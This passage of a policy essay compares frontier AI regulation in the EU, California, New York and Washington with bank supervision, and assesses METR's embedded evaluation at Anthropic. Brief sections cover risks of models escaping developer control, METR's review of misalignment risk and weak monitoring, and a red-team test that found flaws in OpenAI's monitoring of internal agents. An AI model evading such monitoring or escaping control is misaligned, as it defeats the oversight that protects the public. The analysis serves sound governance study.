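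This is stricter than most developers' own frameworks, which do not require a judgement on the total. But two careful developers could follow the same steps and accept very different risks. In the earlier example of 50 would-be attackers, the yearly chance of a successful attack was 0.1 per cent with safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of them from using the model, and 0.5 per cent with safeguards that stopped 90 per cent. (Ten times as many attackers could use the model with the weaker safeguards, but the risk rose only fivefold because about half of the 0.1 per cent came from blocked attackers who tried anyway without AI.) One developer could require the stronger safeguards and another could accept the weaker ones. Both could define measurable tiers and explain their reasoning, and the Code sets no figure that would rule out the weaker safeguards.

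Developers have just as much freedom to choose the safety margin. In the example of a five-stage biological attack, the best estimate of the risk was 1 in 3,200, but the true figure could have been as high as 1 in 100. One developer could plan for 1 in 100, while another could simply double the best estimate to 1 in 1,600. Both could call their margins appropriate, even though the first would need far better safeguards.

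The EU differs from the other regimes in what officials can do if a developer's approach to risk is inadequate. A developer that has signed the Code sends its framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these rules, and normally reports on each model by the time it goes on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

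The AI Office can reject a developer's idea of acceptable risk, because criteria that allow too much risk would not meet the duty to reduce it. But with no published level of acceptable risk, the Office would have to argue each case against a company that knows far more about the model. It also doesn't license models in advance, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Office had finished reviewing the information about it. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

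The EU's authority also covers only its own market. A developer that disliked an order could leave Europe and keep selling elsewhere, and Europeans would still be exposed to a pandemic started with the model's help. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

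### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. The definition therefore excludes a case in which a model's bad medical advice kills 60 patients over a year.

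California's definition is only half of a risk threshold because it specifies the size of the disaster but not how likely it may be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also used 50 deaths in its limit for major industrial accidents, but it included a likelihood of 1 in 5,000 a year. The word "material" in California's definition implies that some risks are too small to matter, but each developer has to decide which ones.

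The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, so officials learn at least something about models the public has never seen. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

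California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Accepting too much risk is not a violation.

Suppose one company promises never to release a model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and another sets its limit at 1 in 100. If the first company releases a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a fine. If the second releases a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 200, it has complied with the law, even though that risk is 250 times as high.

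A law of this type requires developers to be honest and consistent, but it doesn't limit how much risk they take. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because a loose or vague limit is harder to break. The fine is small compared with what a firm can earn. The release in the earlier example earned 10 billion dollars, ten thousand times the maximum fine for one violation.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with honesty from developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), warns that lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. Under California's SB 53, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and co-authors call the law a first step and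 want California to expand its capacity to evaluate AI and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's emergency office, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves need not have affected the report's conclusions, but they do suggest that the pool of specialists is small.

Their argument is a good reason to have left a number out of the law in 2025, but a weaker reason to leave it out permanently, since the point of gathering evidence is to use it. The argument also depends on frameworks being specific enough for an official to check. Stelling and colleagues found few that were, and nobody can verify whether a company has kept a promise that it "may consider" pausing.

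### New York

New York nearly set a legal limit on the risk developers could take. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the amended law omits the ban.

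Courts often apply words as vague as "unreasonable" in accident cases. A judge could have asked how likely the disaster was, what another safeguard would have cost and why the developer did without it. The bold company would have had to defend its 1 in 200 risk. Under the amended law, as in California, it would mainly have to show that it did what it said it would.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will be tougher than SB 53 in some respects, since developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office will be able to write rules, charge developers for its costs and publish an annual report.

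Putting the office there makes sense because bank examiners are used to asking whether a firm's board understands its risks. But bank examiners also enforce capital requirements and can order a bank to change course when its governance is poor. The new office will have no comparable standard for how dangerous a model is allowed to be. It could still help by requiring clearer frameworks, which would make it easier to hold developers to them.

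Both states decide which developers to cover partly by how much computing power those developers use. A developer that learned to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law, even though the danger to outsiders would be the same. According to Ziosi and co-authors, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, which could have the same gap.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

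The US federal government relies mostly on developers' promises. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a return to earlier policy, because Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but not to get permission before release.

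A voluntary review can find dangers, and a developer will often want to fix them. But a developer with something to hide can decline the review, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the reviewers find, so the review limits risk only as far as the developer is willing to act on it.

The administration has also tried to limit what states can require. According to the White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed an earlier order in December 2025 against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that differing state laws create. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

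### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, but the signatories agreed that companies should have four layers of controls and audits, each with a rough equivalent in a bank.

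| Layer in the Accord | Closest equivalent in a bank | What the bank has in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Business units and the risk department | Limits that follow from a total the board has approved |
| An internal team that checks the controls and ensures that problems are fixed | Internal audit | Auditors who may not examine anything they helped to design or run |
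| An outside auditor or evaluator | An outside auditor | A supervisor that the bank cannot choose or dismiss |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports | The board's risk committee | A board that must approve the risk appetite |

The Accord copies much of a bank's control system but leaves out the risk appetite, which those controls exist to enforce. Under the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A developer that intended to accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster could therefore get a clean report if its controls kept the risk at that level.

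Tarullo drew the same distinction in banking between how to manage risk and how much risk to take. The six companies agreed on how to manage risk, which was the easier question to agree on.

The Accord also omits three safeguards used in banking: job protection for the chief risk officer, a link between bonuses and risk limits, and reports to a supervisor after serious breaches. Its reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The internal team must also make sure problems are fixed, so it could end up checking its own work.

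In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she may benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the pact's four layers. They use "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable,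 monitorable and enforceable.

Martin thinks this could signal that the government will not use antitrust law against companies that cooperate on safety. If so, it may be the most useful part of the Accord. Developers say they cannot slow down alone, and a shared standard would weaken that excuse. But a risk level that six companies agreed among themselves would still be a risk appetite, because outsiders would have had no part in choosing it.

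The Accord also does not change the companies' finances. Martin argues that moving money from capability to safety makes business sense only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability, and notes that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

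The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This praise is partly justified, because a company could set up a board committee within weeks, and directors who receive an outside evaluator's reports cannot later claim they were not informed. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress did so without adding a limit on risk, the layers would be compulsory, but developers would still decide how much risk to accept.

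### The bill the Senate did not pass

On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The failed request therefore does not show how many senators opposed the bill.

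According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), a bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

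The power to set standards matters most here, because the board could have used it to set limits that developers did not choose. Early access is useful but weaker, because an official who finds a serious flaw on day 40 still needs the authority to act on it before day 45.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Courts can protect a company from an arbitrary official, and a regulator could still have the power to block models if developers had a right to appeal. But if a developer could publish a model's weights during the appeal, a ruling for the regulator would come too late to block the model. A law could prevent this by barring release until the judge rules and requiring a decision within a few weeks.

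Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was still working with two other senators on his own catastrophic risk bill. In mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same draft would have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

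Overriding state laws in exchange for a federal power to block models would be good for the public if the government could actually use that power and did. If the final bill kept the override but dropped the blocking power, it would remove the few duties US developers now have.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In November, he published an outline of federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Under the outline, the government could also block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger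 model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would give people more time to examine each new model. If each model needs 30 days to build its successor, four more generations would take 120 days without a wait. With a 90-day wait before each model could start work, they would take 480 days (4 × 120). With Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, they would take only 176 days.

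A waiting period does not limit risk by itself, however, because the developer could still go ahead on day 91 even if the examination went badly. It would have little effect without the blocking power, and officials would need the wait to decide whether to use that power. Together, the two measures would let someone outside the company stop a model, which is the last question in the table and something no current American law allows.

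Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even the best safety practice at Anthropic woefully inadequate. On that view, a law that only brought every developer up to Anthropic's standard would still allow too much risk.

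Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt their rivals more. If compliance cost every developer 50 million dollars a year, that would be 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company earning 10 billion and 10 per cent for one earning 500 million. Leading developers could also supply most of the experts who write the tests, and a new agency might come to accept whatever those companies already do.

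These are good reasons to design a law carefully. Legislators could exempt small developers whose models are not dangerous, have the regulator choose the evaluators, and publish the evidence behind each standard. The charge of capture applies less well to the most important part of the plan, the power to block risky training, because a government would probably use that power first on the most advanced companies, including Anthropic. Basu reported that Sacks had praised the Accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility". But the Accord lets the biggest developers set their own standards with no agency involved, which should worry anyone concerned about capture at least as much.

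Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves voluntarily. The firm's break-even point is one reason to doubt that they would, and Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry is another.

A regulator with stronger powers could easily become too cautious, because officials get less blame for delaying a cure by blocking a good model than for allowing a disaster. Cruz and others also worry that strict American rules would help China. A stated level of acceptable risk would help with the first problem, because a developer could show that its model was within that level and demand a reason for any refusal. It would not settle the second, which depends on whether China accepts limits of its own.

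If officials could block models but had no set level of acceptable risk to apply, each decision would depend on whichever official handled the case, often with a launch date already fixed. That official would also have to rely on the developer's account of the model unless someone independent had checked it from inside the company.

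## Supervisors inside the firm: what banking shows and what AI evaluators can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. They read the papers that go to directors, question risk staff and look into individual trades. They do not write the bank's risk appetite, but they can impose consequences if the bank ignores its own limits.

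Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the practice of having examiners work inside banks when he promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Bank examiners are a good model for AI evaluators in some ways, but banks have failed with examiners working inside them.

### How examiners challenge a risk appetite

Capital rules sort a bank's assets into broad categories, and Tarullo pointed out that a bank can respond by looking for the riskiest business within each category. Supervisors therefore also examine how the bank decides which risks to take.

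In 2014 the OCC set risk management standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They have much in common with the Financial Stability Board's Principles, including limits, a procedure for breaches and a written risk appetite statement, which the bank's board must approve at least once a year. If a bank doesn't meet the standards, the OCC can demand a plan, normally within 30 days, and can issue an enforceable order if the bank doesn't carry it out.

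Suppose an examiner reads the risk committee's papers at the hypothetical bank, whose bond desk has a limit of 120 million. In March she notices that the desk exceeded its limit in five of the past six months, and that managers granted an exception each time. She asks for the exception memos and finds that nobody showed the committee all five together. In April her agency sends the board a *matter requiring attention*, the usual US name for a formal finding. The letter describes the problem and gives the bank until 30 September to fix it.

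In October the examiners test the fix. If managers are still granting exceptions freely, the agency can lower the bank's rating for management, which may stop it from buying other companies. The next step is often a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement in which the board promises specific changes. If that fails, the agency can fine the bank, remove executives or issue a public order that courts will enforce. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance, and did not lift the cap until June 2025.

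### Capital demands and automatic limits

British and European supervisors can also require a particular bank to hold more capital if they think the standard rules miss some of its risks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve does much of this through its annual stress test. It estimates how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe recession and adds a year of planned dividends. The bank must hold a buffer of that size, or of 2.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets if that is larger.

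Suppose the hypothetical bank has 10 billion of capital and 100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It must hold at least 7 billion of capital, made up of a basic minimum of 4.5 billion and the smallest allowed buffer, 2.5 billion. In this year's test the bank loses 2.9 billion, and it plans to pay 400 million in dividends. Its required buffer rises to the sum of the two, 3.3 billion. This raises its total requirement to 7.8 billion and cuts its risk capacity from 3 billion to 2.2 billion. Nobody has told the directors to change their risk appetite of 1.5 billion, but the margin between that and the bank's capacity has fallen from 1.5 billion to 700 million.

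If capital later falls below 7.8 billion, the rule restricts what the bank may pay to shareholders and in discretionary bonuses.

| Capital (billions) | Largest share of recent profits the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 7.80 | No limit under this rule |
| 6.98 to 7.80 | 60% |
| 6.15 to 6.98 | 40% |
| 5.33 to 6.15 | 20% |
| 4.50 to 5.33 | Nothing |

Tarullo recalled that critics of an earlier version accused the Federal Reserve of taking over a decision that belonged to banks' boards. He replied that limiting payouts is in principle no different from requiring a bank to build up capital, and that some boards had kept paying shareholders before the 2008 crisis while conditions worsened severely. The automatic rule also has an advantage over an examiner's letter, because no official has to decide under pressure to apply it.

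There is decent evidence that close supervision reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get the most attention from examiners, with similar banks that ranked lower by size in their own districts. The closely supervised banks had loans that were less risky, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

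### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners had been inside Silicon Valley Bank for years when it collapsed on 10 March 2023. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure and published it seven weeks later.

The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as these customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term fixed-rate bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

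The bank had breached its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with the breach by changing an assumption in their model.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a bank has 100 million of bonds, funded by 90 million of deposits and 10 million of capital. The bonds lose about 4 per cent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs the bank 8 million. But cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because it can keep paying those customers very little. This gain depends on how long the customers will leave their money there, which the bank has to guess.

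| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of capital lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 44% |
| 3 years | 8.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 26% |

If the bank's limit is 30 per cent of capital, the longer assumption ends the breach, even though the bank has sold no bonds. At Silicon Valley Bank, Barr's team found the new assumption poorly supported. Most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to rely on, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The bank had also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

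The examiners noticed many of the bank's problems, as the dates in Barr's review show.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash, but still rated it satisfactory in this area |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's governance and management ratings and began work on a memorandum of understanding |
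| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the interest-rate model |
| March 2023 | Had not yet delivered the memorandum or a planned downgrade for interest-rate risk |

On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared further runs. Other banks had to cover the cost, then estimated at $20 billion.

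The supervisors had access and ample legal power, but they acted slowly. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. They spent more than seven months on a memorandum they never delivered. Under looser rules for banks of this size, the Federal Reserve also would not stress-test the bank until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the severe scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates.

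A faster memorandum probably wouldn't have saved the bank either. By the end of September 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $16 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap roughly equal to all its capital. Supervisors would have had to act in 2021, when the bank was profitable and they still rated its handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory. They were slow to enforce their findings, and they had also misjudged the most important danger.

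### Looser supervision since 2025

US regulators have since made findings harder to issue. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit them largely to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve told its examiners in November to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork, and planned to cut its supervisory staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. It also changed its ratings so that a large bank can now keep its "well managed" status with one "deficient-1" grade. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company received that grade for governance in August 2022.

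In December 2025 the OCC proposed to apply its 2014 standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would reduce the number covered from 38 to 8. A national bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would no longer have to meet them.

The regulators reasonably argue that managers of a bank with 31 open findings may not know which one could destroy it, and that examiners who write up minor lapses have less time for serious ones. But Silicon Valley Bank's weak governance was visible before its losses were. A supervisor who must first show that a weakness could do material financial harm will probably act later, and the bank will act only after that. The delay would be worse for AI, because the harm that confirmed the examiner's concern might fall on outsiders.

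### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei wants developers to slow down together and sees embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that each keeps its promises. He notes that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

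Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started receiving such access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

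### Whether examiners work without the state

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it. He argues that this kind of monitoring does not work without government power and the threat of heavy fines.

Karpf also expects pay to undermine the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from funders invested in Anthropic will not be independent, while those who earn a fifth as much, working beside Anthropic's staff and analysing the same data, will eventually apply to join the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron collapsed in 2001.

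The Enron comparison only partly supports Karpf's argument. US law already required Enron to have an independent audit, but Enron chose its auditor and paid it large fees for consulting as well as for the audit. A law that required every developer to have evaluators but let the developer choose and pay them could fail in the same way.

Bank supervisors have been vulnerable to capture even though they have the authority of the state. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its staff too deferential to the banks. Supervisors' moves to private employers are a less clear sign of capture. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private employers when enforcement was intense. This fits better with banks hiring people who understand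 strict rules than with banks rewarding people who had been lenient.

Supervisors also use simple rules to keep examiners independent. US law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined, and the OCC regularly moves its lead examiners to different banks. Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees, so no bank can stop paying an examiner it dislikes. AI evaluators could be funded the same way, with a public body collecting the money from developers and choosing the team. A team of 50 people earning $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

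### The case against METR

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, for reasons specific to METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR also had only about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands.

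METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

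METR confirms it uses significant amounts of free tokens, but says it accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, so it probably does not depend heavily on any one $10 million grant.

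The most serious of these complaints is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and no conflict-of-interest policy at METR can solve that. More staff would help, but JPMorgan Chase's traders in London lost more than $6 billion in 2012 even though the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. Indirect funding is a weak reason to expect bias, because METR has many other donors. Friendship with the people you are assessing is a better reason, because it can affect which questions you ask without anyone noticing.

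### What METR's reviews found

METR appears willing to criticise Anthropic in its published work. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that AI would automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

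In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and that its methods might not detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

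Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and they worked under older terms that let the company block publication. Anthropic did not block or redact their review, and they made only minor changes after its comments. But a risk that is low because models are weak can rise with the next model, so their agreement that the risk was low is not very reassuring.

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. The work began before Amodei's September promise and ended two weeks after the October announcement, so it is only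 an early test of embedded evaluation.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

This finding bears on Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which depends partly on a doubling in the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that the speed-up was still below a factor of two, but in the private version of the same report it put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative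 than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had. This was 118 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed it.

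Anthropic clarified the threshold a week before that date, and an examiner would also ask about that. The change seems reasonable in itself, and it is not comparable to the unsupported assumption at Silicon Valley Bank. But when a firm redefines a measure while close to a limit, an examiner should ask for the result under both the old and new definitions.

### Who controls the evidence

Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

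Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Amodei wants embedded evaluators so that developers can verify each other's promises to slow down, and this check would have been a good example. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bank could not cancel part of its own examination.

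METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The episode supports Karpf's prediction that the company would recruit its evaluators, though this one stayed at METR. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The reviews are good evidence against the claim that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic tells it. They cannot show whether social ties or fear of losing access kept METR from asking harder questions, since those questions would not appear in a published review. The reviews strongly support the complaint that METR lacks authority. Anthropic decided what METR could see and which evidence the public could read, and it did not have to act on any of METR's criticisms.

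### Which powers could carry over

| Power | US bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See internal records | Yes, by law | By agreement, and the company can refuse requests |
| Tell the public | Usually keeps findings confidential | Publishes its conclusions, with redactions |
| Set deadlines for fixing problems | Yes | No |
| Order an activity to stop | Yes | No |
| Stay if the firm wants it to leave | Yes | No |

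Access is the part of bank supervision that carries over most easily to AI. Anthropic has shown that outsiders can work with its internal data without stopping the company's work, and other developers have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A law could make this access a right and let evaluators try unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked to try unreleased models at Anthropic nor received permission to.

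Reporting is harder, because Anthropic could have a good reason for secrecy if details that help rivals go faster might increase the danger. Banks face a similar problem, since news of a serious finding could start a run, and they solve it by showing everything to officials who must keep it confidential. Evaluators could likewise send an unredacted report to a public body and publish a shorter one. Mowshowitz favours a version of this, and has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Evaluators would also need legal protection against losing their access or their jobs for what they report.

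Confidential reporting also leaves outsiders uninformed. Silicon Valley Bank's customers, for example, did not know about its 31 open supervisory findings. The public can tolerate this secrecy only if the officials who know the facts can act on them and must later explain what they did, as Barr's review did for the Federal Reserve.

Deadlines would need to suit the speed of AI development. Supervisors spent more than seven months on one memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank. If Anthropic worked at twice its old pace, it would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than fourteen months. Tying a deadline to the developer's next step would make more sense. For example, a developer might have to fix a serious flaw in its monitoring before it used a new model for research, however long that took.

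Someone would then have to check the company's fix. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this. A bank examiner would normally keep the finding open until someone had tested the fix.

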